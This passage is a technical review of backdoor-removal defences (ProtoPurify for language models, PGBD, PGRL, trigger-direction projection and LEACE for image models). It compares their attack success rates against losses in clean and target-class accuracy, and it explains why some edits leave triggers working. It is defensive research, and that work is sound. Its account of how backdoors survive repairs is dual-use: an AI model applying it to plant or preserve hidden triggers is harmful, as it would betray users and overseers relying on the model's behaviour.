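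As a control, they removed the same number of directions but chose the ones most closely shared with clean fine-tuning. Three attacks still worked between 72% and 93% of the time, a fourth fell to 4.5% and two stopped completely. The captions scored 8 to 16 points lower on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human-written captions, than when the unshared directions were removed. Yang and colleagues think the two attacks stopped because a backdoor needs some of the task's own directions to produce its output. Damaging the task enough can therefore disable the attack too, which may be what happened on Emotion.

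### What the subtraction leaves behind

Subtracting the clean copy's update removes t completely only if both copies learned the task in exactly the same way. Their training data differed slightly, so they won't have learned it identically. The backdoor may also have changed how the model uses a skill that the task needs, and the subtraction does not remove that change. Chen and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.27 between backdoor vectors and clean ones, which suggests some overlap.

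Their scores for individual weight matrices support the same conclusion. An attention block has four matrices: query, key, value and output. In clean fine-tuned models, the average match with the prototype was about 0.75 in the query and output matrices, 0.37 in the key and value matrices, and 0.40 in the MLP blocks. In models with CBA, the query and output scores were slightly lower, at 0.73 and 0.70, while all the other scores were higher. The prototype thus matches the model best in the two matrices where this backdoor does not raise the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary task adaptation has more influence on these matrices.

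The raw scores also depend on how large the prototype's entries are in each matrix, so a high score doesn't prove that task content is present. But ProtoPurify sets its threshold separately for each matrix, so it will shrink the best-matching parts of the query and output matrices whether or not they are related to a backdoor.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues varied the purification strength α from 0.7 to 1.3. The attack success rate fell as α increased. Clean accuracy stayed fairly high up to about 1, then quickly collapsed to zero. If the selected parts responded only to the trigger, a defender could set their strength to any value without affecting clean inputs.

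When α exceeds 1, the multiplier 1 − α is negative. At α = 1.1, a task part of strength 4 becomes −0.4, so it pushes the output in the opposite direction from what the model learned. It is odd that accuracy on ordinary inputs collapses so abruptly, because α = 0.9 leaves the same part at +0.4, which is equally far from the base model. Whatever the full explanation, ordinary inputs must be using the selected parts, since their accuracy changed.

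The parts that ProtoPurify selects seem to carry ordinary behaviour even after the subtraction, because clean accuracy falls when an attacker amplifies them in advance. On Emotion with CBA, multiplying their strengths by 1.5 lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 48.3%, and multiplying them by 2 made the output incoherent. In another version, the attacker had the defender's actual prototype and used a factor of 1.2. Clean accuracy, averaged over four attacks, fell from 82.7% to 79.5% on Emotion and from 95.7% to 93.2% on SST-2.

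### Averages and principal components

Another way to combine the backdoor vectors is principal component analysis (PCA), which Chen and colleagues tried. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, after subtracting their average from each one. This subtraction is odd for a prototype, because the average contains the shared pattern.

For example, the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) have an average of (4, 0). PCA subtracts that average, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the direction of greatest variation is (0, 1). The method then scales this direction to the average length of the original vectors, which gives a prototype of about (0, 4.1). This prototype is perpendicular to (4, 0), the component the two vectors share.

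In practice PCA did worse than averaging, though not as badly as this example might suggest:

| Prototype | Emotion: ASR | Emotion: clean accuracy | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.7% | 78.1% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| PCA | 17.0% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 77.8% |

These figures are averages over the four attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that PCA amplifies variation that is specific to a dataset or irrelevant to the attack, which would explain the extra loss of accuracy. PCA probably still works as well as it does because real backdoor vectors differ in strength. If one simulated backdoor changes the weights much more than another, the shared direction is also a direction of large variation, and PCA recovers some of it. For BadEdit on Emotion, PCA removed more of the backdoor than averaging did (an ASR of 5.4% against 10.1%), but clean accuracy was lower (41.8%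 against 49.2%).

### Choosing among prototypes

The step that picks a prototype may worsen contamination, because containing either task knowledge or the backdoor can make a candidate more similar to the customer's whole update.

In the four-part example, the customer's update is (4, 3, 2, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.68 to the good prototype, (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and 0.94 to the contaminated one, (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Given both, the defender would choose the contaminated prototype and erase the task. Chen and colleagues do not raise this problem, but it follows from the formula. How often it matters depends on how much task content the subtraction leaves in the candidates.

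One of their own experiments suggests that similarity to the customer's task can be useful. They assumed that the defender had a rough idea of the task, and compared a collection of simulated backdoors that included related tasks with one that did not. Including related tasks lowered the ASR from 12.2% to 4.2% on a dataset resembling Emotion, and from 16.5% to 13.1% on one resembling SST-2. It also raised clean accuracy from 50.1% to 54.1% on the first dataset and from 84.6% to 87.9% on the second.

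If related tasks mainly contributed task knowledge, accuracy should have fallen. More likely, a backdoor planted during a similar task resembles the real one more closely, and the subtraction removes enough of the task for this benefit to outweigh the task knowledge that remains. The experiment covers only two datasets, and it concerns which vectors go into the collection. A direct test of the selection rule would repair the same model with each candidate in turn and check whether the most similar one preserves the most accuracy.

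### Protecting the lower layers

Restricting the edit to the upper layers limits the harm from whatever task knowledge remains. Chen and colleagues varied the boundary from layer 2 to layer 8. A deeper boundary protected more of the model and raised clean accuracy, but it also raised the ASR because fewer of the layers that carried the backdoor could be edited. The automatic rule chose boundaries that gave an ASR of 6.3% and an accuracy of 90.2% on Emotion, and 4.4% and 89.1% on SST-2.

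The lower layers handle the basic features of language, so an unwanted overlap with the prototype there would probably affect everything the model does, while an overlap in a higher layer may affect only one kind of answer.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a method that removes an estimated backdoor direction from a language model's weights. Editing only the middle and later layers lowered a measure of general capability by 0.21%. Editing the early layers as well removed the backdoor completely, but it raised the capability loss to 3.45–4.05% and quadrupled the average shift in the model's output probabilities.

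### The accuracy lost in ordinary use

Even with the subtraction and the boundary in place, the loss of clean accuracy often exceeds the 3% limit in Chen and colleagues' summary. These are the clean accuracies for Llama3-8B on three of the five datasets, before and after the repair:

| Dataset | BadNet | BadEdit | CBA | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 88.7% → 86.8% | 53.4% → 49.2% | 93.8% → 90.2% | 94.9% → 86.1% |
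| MNLI | 86.6% → 83.1% | 44.6% → 64.3% | 89.8% → 86.9% | 47.0% → 45.8% |
| QQP | 85.3% → 81.2% | 60.0% → 69.4% | 93.5% → 90.5% | 91.2% → 87.0% |

Accuracy fell by three points or more in seven of the twelve tests. The largest loss was 8.8 points, for VPI on Emotion, and the loss for VPI on CoLA was about as large. On SST-2, the loss was either at most about five points or as much as nine, depending on which of Chen and colleagues' conflicting tables is correct.

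VPI's trigger is a topic, which a model must recognise with much the same features it uses for ordinary text, so the backdoor and the task may overlap more than in the other attacks. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral-7B lost only 1.3 points on average when ProtoPurify removed the VPI backdoor.

The two large rises in the BadEdit column, where the repair undid some of the attack's damage, also lower the overall average loss. Without BadEdit, the average loss across the five datasets is 3.7 points for Llama3-8B and 1.8 for Mistral-7B.

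Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, examine this problem in image classifiers. Researchers usually measure the damage from a repair as the backdoored model's accuracy before the repair minus its accuracy afterwards. This difference reflects both the damage from the repair and the condition in which the attack left the model. Some of the backdoored models in a widely used benchmark start with low accuracy simply because the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, never comes down during training. Repairs based on fine-tuning then appear to improve these models.

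Xu and colleagues propose running the same repair on a "twin", a model trained in the same way but with little or no poisoned data. They trained twins with the settings for the WaNet attack, and repairs based on fine-tuning seemed to raise accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When they corrected only the learning-rate schedule, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. They also compared eight defences using BadNets settings. Seven lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth destroyed its accuracy.

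Chen and colleagues ran ProtoPurify on clean fine-tuned models. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.4% on Emotion and from 92.8% to 90.2% on SST-2. A service that applied it to every submission would therefore make customers' clean models slightly less accurate.

The Emotion result also gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss is unrelated to a backdoor. A clean model lost 1.6 points, while the models with BadNet, CBA and VPI lost 1.9, 3.6 and 8.8. Editing alone could therefore account for nearly all of the BadNet model's loss, while most of the VPI model's loss seems to depend on the backdoor. But the clean models don't match the backdoored ones in every other respect. Before the repair, they were less accurate than the CBA and VPI models on Emotion, and less accurate than all four backdoored models on SST-2. The training probably differed in some other way, so a difference of a point or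 two between the losses may mean nothing.

Only Chen and colleagues appear to have published tests of ProtoPurify. Fu and Gao (2026) re-ran several other weight-editing methods in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, but not ProtoPurify. An independent test would be especially useful for the accuracy figures, because the tables conflict and the differences are small.

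## Class prototypes as guides for retraining

ProtoPurify's prototype represents what backdoors have in common. In image classifiers, a prototype more often represents a class and is the average of the activations that clean pictures of that class produce in one layer. The defender can compute this average without simulating attacks, and uses it to guide retraining instead of removing it from the weights.

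*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam et al., 2025) uses class prototypes to repair a trained model. Its method, PGBD, requires the backdoored classifier, the target class and a set of clean pictures about 5% the size of the training data. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, that is 2,500 pictures. A defender who doesn't know the target class can usually infer it with Neural Cleanse, an older tool that searches class by class for a small pattern that makes the model assign every picture to that class. The pattern for the target class tends to be unusually small.

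### The direction towards the target class

Let f(x) be the activations that picture x produces in the network's last convolutional layer. The prototype P_c is roughly the average of f(x) over the clean pictures in class c. (In practice, Amula and colleagues sort each class into three clusters and average the three centres.) If t is the target class, the Prototype Activation Vector (PAV) for class c is

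V_c = P_t − P_c,

which points from the average cat, say, to the average truck.

The PAV stands in for a direction that the defender can't measure without triggered pictures. When an attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a cat, the picture's activations move from the region where cats lie towards the target class. Amula and colleagues had the real triggers, so they could compare this movement with the PAV, and they found that the two directions lined up closely in the last convolutional layer. Some earlier defences require triggered pictures to land on the target prototype, but PGBD requires only that they move roughly towards it.

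### The penalty

The defender fine-tunes the model on the clean pictures with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L_p = ‖f(x) − P_c‖²

L_s = cos(∇L_p, V_c)

L = L_o + λL_s.

L_o is the ordinary classification loss, which is high when the model gives a clean picture the wrong label. L_p is the squared distance between a picture's activations, f(x), and its class prototype, P_c, which is the average for that class. The gradient of L_p with respect to the activations is 2(f(x) − P_c), which points from the prototype to the picture. L_s is therefore the cosine similarity between this displacement and the direction of the target class.

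Suppose the cat prototype is (1, 1) and the truck prototype is (5, 1), so V = (4, 0). A cat picture at (2, 2) has a displacement of (1, 1) and an L_s of 0.71. With λ = 10, the value used in most of the tests, this adds 7.1 to the loss. A cat picture at (0, 2) has an L_s of −0.71, which subtracts 7.1 from the loss. Training therefore changes the weights so that cat pictures land further to the left.

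The cosine ignores length, so a cat at (1.1, 1.1), which is almost exactly average, gets the same penalty as the one at (2, 2). Displacements from an average also sum to zero, so some clean pictures in every class will lean towards the target, whatever the trigger is. PGBD penalises this ordinary variation along with the backdoor. The penalty also continues after the lean has gone, because L_s keeps falling until the picture leans directly away from the target. The appendix to the preprint *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) recommends stopping early to avoid over-correction, which lowers clean accuracy.

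The classification loss, L_o, limits the damage. If a weight change makes the model worse at recognising clean cats or trucks, L_o rises and training counteracts the change. This applies to the target class too, since the clean set contains pictures of it. For those pictures V is zero, so presumably the penalty disappears and only L_o affects them. A small λ preserves accuracy but leaves the backdoor working, while a large λ removes the backdoor but reduces accuracy. Values between 1 and 50 gave acceptable results.

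The prototypes move as the model changes, so the defender recalculates them every five epochs (passes through the clean data) and mixes three parts of each new prototype with one part of the old. The repair takes 35 epochs, or about 20 to 26 minutes on one modest graphics card.

An optional step uses the features of DINO, a large image model trained on far more varied pictures. A small linear module translates the prototypes into DINO's activation space, where the defender subtracts them, and then translates the difference back. Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, the repair lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 87.2% with the translation and to 77.3% without it. The ASR after the repair was slightly higher with the translation, at 3.0% against 1.5%. The choice of direction therefore strongly affects collateral damage, even when either choice removes the backdoor.

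### Results on standard attacks

Amula and colleagues compared PGBD with five other ways of retraining a model on clean data. Two of these, plain fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), also appeared in the ProtoPurify tests. The third, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the model towards weights that can be changed slightly without much effect. I-BAU searches for changes to the input that make the model misclassify it, then trains the model to classify correctly despite them. MCL reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to separate triggered pictures from the target class.

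The attacks included Trojan, another patch attack, which used an unusually large patch in these tests, and IAB, which generates a different trigger for each picture. The table shows ASR followed by clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.9% / 92.3% | 8.4% / 92.7% | 1.1% / 92.3% | 1.8% / 89.6% | 0.8% / 90.7% |
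| Trojan | 100.0% / 93.0% | 99.9% / 93.3% | 88.1% / 93.0% | 10.4% / 63.9% | 6.8% / 83.6% |
| Blended | 92.9% / 93.1% | 92.4% / 93.5% | 49.7% / 93.0% | 2.3% / 81.5% | 4.9% / 86.1% |
| SIG | 89.0% / 92.9% | 83.9% / 93.5% | 37.5% / 93.2% | 18.0% / 89.2% | 0.3% / 87.2% |
| WaNet | 97.6% / 90.0% | 18.4% / 93.4% | 0.1% / 93.7% | 1.3% / 90.9% | 2.4% / 88.5% |
| IAB | 91.0% / 90.5% | 84.4% / 93.1% | 8.0% / 93.1% | 10.2% / 91.5% | 2.7% / 89.4% |

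PGBD is the only method in the table that brings every ASR below 10%. MCL, which is not in the table, also does so and beats PGBD on Blended, but its average clean accuracy is about three points lower. FT-SAM is the better choice against WaNet and arguably BadNets, since it removes those backdoors without lowering accuracy, but PGBD also works on the attacks that FT-SAM barely affects.

Compared with plain fine-tuning on clean data, PGBD leaves accuracy 4.9 points lower on WaNet and 5.6 points lower on average across the six attacks. The loss on WaNet is only 1.4 points when measured from the model's accuracy before PGBD. However, plain fine-tuning raised that accuracy to 93.4%, so the model had room to improve, much like the ones Xu and colleagues examined in *TARE*.

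The losses were larger on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, clean accuracy fell from about 57% to between 41% and 48%, and the trigger still worked 14% to 21% of the time. On a set of German traffic signs, three of the four repairs lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, but removing the Blended backdoor lowered it by 12.5.

Amula and colleagues rank the methods by a score of their own, which averages the fraction of accuracy kept and the fraction of ASR removed. PGBD has the best average score for most attacks, but the score is lenient. A repair that does nothing gets 0.5, because it keeps all the accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model that assigns every picture to the same class, other than the attacker's target, gets about 0.55. It would get about 0.1 on the "fidelity" score that Reese and colleagues used, which multiplies instead of averaging. According to the preprint,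 each rival's result comes from whichever of 50 epochs had the highest score. Calculating that score requires triggered pictures, which a real defender doesn't have.

PGBD remained effective against an attacker who trains the model to represent triggered and clean pictures similarly. With a patch trigger, the ASR fell from 98.1% to 0.3% and clean accuracy did not fall. With WaNet's warping as the trigger, the ASR fell from 93.2% to 0.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 85.2% to 74.6%.

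### Real objects as triggers

A semantic trigger is an ordinary object that belongs in the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses. An attacker can wear the sunglasses instead of altering the picture. Amula and colleagues describe PGBD as the first successful defence against such triggers.

The test uses a public collection of celebrity photographs, with ten people for each trigger. One trigger is real sunglasses, which vary from picture to picture. The others, a face tattoo and several kinds of mask, come from Snapchat filters. Each cell again shows ASR followed by clean accuracy.

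| Trigger | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.2% / 93.3% | 74.5% / 98.3% | 26.0% / 89.4% | 5.0% / 71.7% |
| Tattoo | 72.1% / 78.4% | 31.9% / 92.3% | 9.2% / 92.3% | 2.4% / 86.5% |
| Masks | 99.7% / 69.2% | 21.1% / 73.1% | 48.2% / 75.9% | 3.3% / 63.5% |

PGBD suppresses all three triggers, and the difference is greatest for the two that vary in appearance. However, it loses 27 points of accuracy in the sunglasses test. The penalty is probably responsible, because plain fine-tuning reached 98.3% accuracy with the clean photographs. The preprint lists a λ of 25 for this test instead of the usual 10, and a defender without triggered photographs would have no obvious way of knowing that the higher value was needed.

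The tests use only 40 to 50 photographs per person, so a few mistakes can noticeably shift the percentages. A low ASR means only that the repaired model seldom predicts the attacker's target. The model may still fail to recognise the person wearing the sunglasses.

### When the target class is unknown

A defender who doesn't trust the inferred target can use a variant called NT-PGBD, which treats each class as the target in turn. On CIFAR-10 it runs for three epochs per class, or 30 in total. With 100 classes it needs at least 100 epochs.

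On CIFAR-10, the variant did about as well as ordinary PGBD against BadNets, WaNet and IAB. It was clearly worse against Trojan (19.5% ASR, 73.2% clean accuracy) and Blended (13.3% ASR, 83.5% clean accuracy). Its CIFAR-100 results are hard to use because three of the four pairs of figures in the preprint are identical to pairs reported for the celebrity photographs.

NT-PGBD is most useful when an attack has no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one, so it labels a cat as a deer and a deer as a dog. Against a patch trigger of this kind, NT-PGBD lowered the ASR from 85.1% to 1.0% and raised clean accuracy from 89.6% to 91.2%.

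### What the average accuracy may hide

Neither version of the PGBD paper reports accuracy for the target class or any other individual class. This gap matters because the method pushes every other class away from the target. If the target is "cat", for example, the penalty discourages the model from representing cat-like features in dogs that have them, which may make unusual cats harder to tell from dogs.

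The overall figures can't rule this out. The BadNets repair lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and the Trojan repair by 9.4. If all the new errors fell in the target class, they would affect a sixth of that class's examples after the BadNets repair and nearly all of them after the Trojan repair.

In one of the preprint's experiments, the group repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with four different target classes, identified by number. In the dataset's standard numbering, these are aeroplane, cat, dog and truck. Repairing the model reduced clean accuracy by 5.2 points when the target was the cat, 5.0 for the dog, 1.7 for the aeroplane and 0.5 for the truck. Image models confuse cats and dogs more often than any other classes, so the damage may well be greater when the target closely resembles another class. But each figure seems to come from a single model, and accuracy fell least for the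 truck, even though trucks look a lot like cars.

The inexact direction of PGBD's vector doesn't seem to be the main cause of the damage. The preprint tests a more exact variant, ST-PGBD, which replaces the target prototype with the average activations of triggered pictures, so that the vector follows the trigger's actual effect. The defender normally has to reconstruct the trigger, but in one experiment the group supplied the attacker's real one. Average clean accuracy over five attacks was 86.4%, slightly below ordinary PGBD's 87.2%. Triggered pictures end up near the target class anyway, so the two vectors probably point in much the same direction, a problem discussed in the next section.

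In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) push classes apart more bluntly and acknowledge the damage this does. Their method acts on logits, the scores a classifier gives each class before it chooses one. For every clean picture outside the target class, the target's score must be at least 3 below the highest other score. The method ignores the labels of pictures in the target class, and this can continue until the model recognises that class no better than by guessing. It then cuts the connections to the target class that changed most and fine-tunes on all the classes to restore the lost one. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 96.0% to 0.4% and overall accuracy from 96.4% to 95.9%. PGBD has no such recovery stage, but it trains on the target class's correct labels throughout.

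Another option is to avoid using the target prototype at all. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the shortest vector s that would move every clean picture into a given class when added to its activations in the layer before the classifier. If w_k is the classifier's weight vector for class k, they minimise ½‖s‖² subject to

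(w_k − w_j)ᵀ(f(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every clean picture x and every other class j. An unusually short s reveals the target class, since the attack has made that class easy to reach. They then fine-tune the model so that pictures keep their true labels even after the shift, with the ordinary classification loss alongside.

The PAV points to where typical members of the target class lie, whereas s is only the shortest way across the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the PAV closely matched the changes caused by the real trigger. But it could still harm the target class. If a shifted dog lands where a real cat already lies, the two parts of the loss train the model to give the same point different labels, "dog" and "cat".

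### Prototypes while training on poisoned data

A defender who trains the model can use prototypes earlier, to keep the backdoor from forming. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has the whole poisoned training set and ten pictures per class known to be clean. The method needs far less clean data than PGBD, but it can't help someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

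Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL) first trains the network for five epochs on the clean pictures alone. It scales each picture's activation vector to length 1 and averages the clean vectors in each class to get that class's prototype. It then gives every training picture a provisional label, based mainly on the prototype the picture most resembles. Early in training, nearly all the pictures may be closest to the same prototype, so the method also spreads the provisional labels roughly evenly over the classes. The defender can change this if the classes are known to differ in size. The model learns from a picture only if its provisional label matches its label in the dataset. A cat picture with a trigger and the label "truck" should fail this check.

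The check works only if the model hasn't already learned the trigger. Once it has, a picture of a cat with the trigger lies close to the truck prototype and passes the check. The check also misses attacks that poison only pictures of the target class, because their labels are correct. PGRL therefore gives each picture that passes a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how close its activations are to those of the clean pictures with the same label. A negative weight makes the model unlearn the picture, but only until the model no longer predicts that label for it.

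Guo and colleagues tested both parts on CIFAR-10 against three attacks. Pattern is an ordinary relabelling attack. Freq poisons only the target class and leaves the labels unchanged. AdapBlend adds "cover samples", which have the trigger but the correct label. These make poisoned pictures harder to pick out by their activations, but also slow the learning of the backdoor. The table shows the share of poisoned pictures each part detected when 5% or 0.3% of the training data was poisoned.

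| Attack | Label check only | Weights only | PGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 1% / 5% | 98% / 99% | 99% / 100% |
| AdapBlend | 98% / 95% | 99% / 7% | 96% / 86% |
| Freq | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% | 93% / 93% |

Each part makes up for the other's main weakness. The combined method wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the clean pictures. Its models had accuracies above 91% and ASRs below 2% in all six tests, although a revised version of the paper gives only accuracies above 90% and ASRs below 10%. Each of the eight other defences left an ASR above 60% against at least one attack. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 without a defence. On a larger task with 540,000 ImageNet pictures, PGRL had an accuracy of 66% and an ASR of 1%, while undefended training had an accuracy of 67% and an ASR of 97%.

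Ordinary performance suffers here when the method mistakes clean pictures for poisoned ones. PGRL makes the label check more reliable by taking a majority vote over six altered copies of each picture, such as rotated or cropped ones. With only one copy, it wrongly flagged 31% of the clean pictures and accuracy fell to 67%, even though the ASR was just 1%. Unusual members of a class are presumably most at risk, since ten examples can't represent every kind of truck. Guo and colleagues don't report target-class accuracy either, so their results don't show whether some classes lose more accuracy than others.

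## Trigger directions that coincide with the target class

Subtracting a clean copy's update keeps much of the task knowledge out of ProtoPurify's prototype. The overlap between a trigger and its target class is harder to avoid, because the attack creates it. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label every triggered picture "aeroplane". The network's last layer computes an aeroplane score by comparing a picture's activations with the same fixed weights it uses for real aeroplanes. The easiest way to raise the score is to move the activations towards those weights. The trigger's direction may then be almost identical to the direction that identifies aeroplanes, so suppressing the trigger would also suppress what the network uses to recognise real ones.

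### The direction of the trigger

Yu measured this overlap in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures poisoned and "aeroplane" as the target class. Yu tested the BadNets, WaNet, Blended and SIG attacks, with three training runs for each. The defender had 5,000 training pictures, each with and without the attacker's actual trigger, which is far more help than a real defender would have.

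Let H_c be a table of the clean pictures' activations just before the last layer, with one row per picture and 512 columns. H_t is the same table for the triggered versions. The difference

D = H_t − H_c

shows how the trigger moves each picture. SVD finds the directions in which D is largest, and the defender projects the first k of them out of every picture's activations with the matrix I − αUUᵀ.

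Yu tried nine values of k from 1 to 256 and six strengths α, and chose the combination with the lowest sum of ASR and lost clean accuracy. For all four attacks, that combination removed a single direction u at full strength.

That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with the last layer's weights for "aeroplane". *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the trigger direction raises mainly the target class's score in the last layer. The overlap also complicates detection. A target class can look unusual partly because of its own ordinary features, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* points out.

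A small example shows what a cosine of 0.96 means for real aeroplanes. Let the aeroplane weights be w = (1, 0) and the trigger direction u = (0.96, 0.28), which has length 1. A feature that lies exactly along the aeroplane weights, h = (10, 0), has an aeroplane score of w·h = 10. Since u·h = 9.6, the projection gives

(10, 0) − 9.6 × (0.96, 0.28) = (0.784, −2.688).

The aeroplane score has fallen from 10 to 0.784. In general, the projection removes a fraction of this score equal to the square of the cosine, here 0.96², or about 92%. Averaged over the four attacks, the network's accuracy on real aeroplanes fell from 96.9% to 76.5%. Accuracy fell by less than the score because real aeroplanes don't lie exactly along the weights, and the other classes' scores also change.

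Overall clean accuracy fell by less than two points, and the target class can account for all of that loss.

### When projection changes the answer

One might expect such a damaging edit at least to stop the attack. It did so only for BadNets:

| Attack | Cosine of u with target weights | ASR after best projection | Clean accuracy lost | Target's average lead after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
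| BadNets | 0.960 | 13.9% | 1.9 points | −0.67 |
| WaNet | 0.967 | 68.3% | 2.3 points | +0.11 |
| Blended | 0.961 | 88.8% | 2.0 points | +0.44 |
| SIG | 0.928 | 94.1% | 0.8 points | +0.75 |

The last column comes from a condition that Yu derives for a single picture. Before the projection, the target's score exceeds the best other score by a margin m. The projection lowers the target's score by δ_t and raises the best other score by δ_o. The target's lead is then

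m − (δ_t + δ_o),

and the network changes its answer if this is negative. For a single direction, δ_t is (u·h)(u·w), where h is the picture's activations and w the target's weights.

Suppose a triggered cat image has an aeroplane score of 9 and a cat score of 4, so the aeroplane's lead, m, is 5. The projection lowers the aeroplane score by 3 and raises the cat score by 1. This reduces the lead to 5 − (3 + 1) = 1, so the network still classifies the image as an aeroplane. If the aeroplane score had started at 7.5, m would have been 3.5, and the same changes would have reduced the lead to −0.5, so the network would have classified the image as a cat. A projection can therefore remove exactly the right direction and lower the target's score substantially but still leave the attack working.

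Yu calls this quantity a predictor of whether projection will work, and reports a correlation of −0.98 between its average and the share of pictures whose label changes. The strong correlation is unsurprising because the quantity is the target class's lead after the projection, which almost has to track how often the target loses. A defender also needs triggered pictures to calculate it, and could just as easily run the projection on them and count how many labels change.

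The condition is more useful as a diagnosis. It shows that the defender found the trigger's direction, but the target's lead was too large for the edit to overcome. Yu also ruled out two other explanations. Unlike the other attacks, the BadNets patch affects only a small area in the early layers, but this can't explain why WaNet is easier to remove than SIG. The number of directions needed to describe D had a correlation of 0.98 with success in one training run, but only 0.28 over all the runs.

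Some of Yu's other measurements may explain why the lead survives. In one run, the cosine similarity between clean and triggered activations in the final block was about 0.45 for BadNets, 0.37 for WaNet, 0.32 for Blended and 0.30 for SIG. The ASRs after projection follow the same order. Perhaps the harder triggers overwrite more of the picture's content, so that removing the "aeroplane" part of a triggered cat picture leaves little of the cat, but four values from one run can't establish this.

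A second clue comes from a test in which Yu replaced suspicious activations with zeros. This left the last layer with no features, so its output depended only on the bias, a fixed number added to each class's score. The network still classified 99.8% of triggered pictures as the target. Poisoning had made "aeroplane" the label of about a fifth of the training pictures, twice its normal share, which may have made it the network's default answer. Removing the trigger's contribution won't correct the label unless the remaining features are strong enough to outweigh that default.

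### A projection that works, and what it costs

Projection can remove backdoors when a defender applies it throughout a network. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied image models that split a picture into patches and pass information between them. They too had the real trigger, and they present their edit as a way to study backdoors, not as a practical defence. They averaged the differences between triggered and clean activations at each layer to get a direction, and picked the layer where adding or subtracting it began to affect the output most sharply. They then removed this direction, r, from every weight matrix that contributes to the model's running representation of the picture:

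W(new) = W − rrᵀW.

Averaged over 33 models, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models also classified 64.7% of the triggered pictures correctly, up from 2.1%.

However, some target classes are severely damaged, which the average accuracy does not show. The appendix reports recall for models trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Recall here is apparently the accuracy on the target class, since every value is a whole percentage, as it would be for one class with 100 test pictures. The table shows the results with 5% of the training data poisoned. SSBA adds a different faint pattern to each picture, BPP reduces the number of colours, and TrojanNN is the patch attack called Trojan in the PGBD tests.

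| Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% → 0.0% | 81.5% → 81.8% | 91% → 70% |
| Blended | 99.5% → 53.9% | 82.5% → 81.9% | 92% → 81% |
| WaNet | 75.8% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 70.9% | 75% → 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% → 0.1% | 82.3% → 82.8% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% → 0.0% | 71.9% → 71.7% | 73% → 38% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% → 0.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% | 90% → 0% |

After the TrojanNN repair, the model recognised no members of the target class, but its clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Karayalçin and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as minimal, which is true of the average. The damage was usually milder on Tiny ImageNet. With 10% poisoning, target-class accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 90% for SSBA, but from 94% to 70% for WaNet.

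It isn't clear why this edit removed attacks that Yu's could not. Yu changed the activations only once, just before the last layer, after the trigger had taken full effect. Removing the direction earlier may let the later layers recognise the original object. But the networks also differed in design, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

The target class matters less when the attacker's output is text. In their captioning models, Yang and colleagues could choose directions that ordinary fine-tuning barely used. But a trigger's direction can still overlap with other behaviour, such as ordinary refusals.

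### Erasing less

A gentler edit might spare the target class. Yu tested two methods designed to remove a chosen property from a model's activations or weights with little other effect, again giving the defender the real trigger. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the more general of them, least-squares concept erasure. It changes each activation vector h to

r(h) = h − M⁺QM(h − μ).

Here μ is the average of all activations, clean and triggered. The matrix M "whitens" the data, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Q keeps only the part that correlates with the presence of the trigger, and M⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from h. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no property, such as the presence of a trigger, the formula removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

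The edit makes the average activation on triggered inputs equal to the average on clean inputs. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can then detect the trigger better than a constant guess, and that no other edit of this form achieves this with a smaller average squared change to the activations. But Yu found that the attack success rate only fell from 99.5% to 99.2%.

How can the backdoor survive if the trigger has become undetectable in this sense? Consider a network with three classes (aeroplane, cat and dog), whose activations are simply the three scores. Clean cats are at (0, 10, 0) and clean dogs at (0, 0, 10). The trigger sends both to (10, 0, 0), and the defender has equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures. LEACE moves them as follows:

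| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (0, 10, 0) | (5, 7.5, −2.5) |
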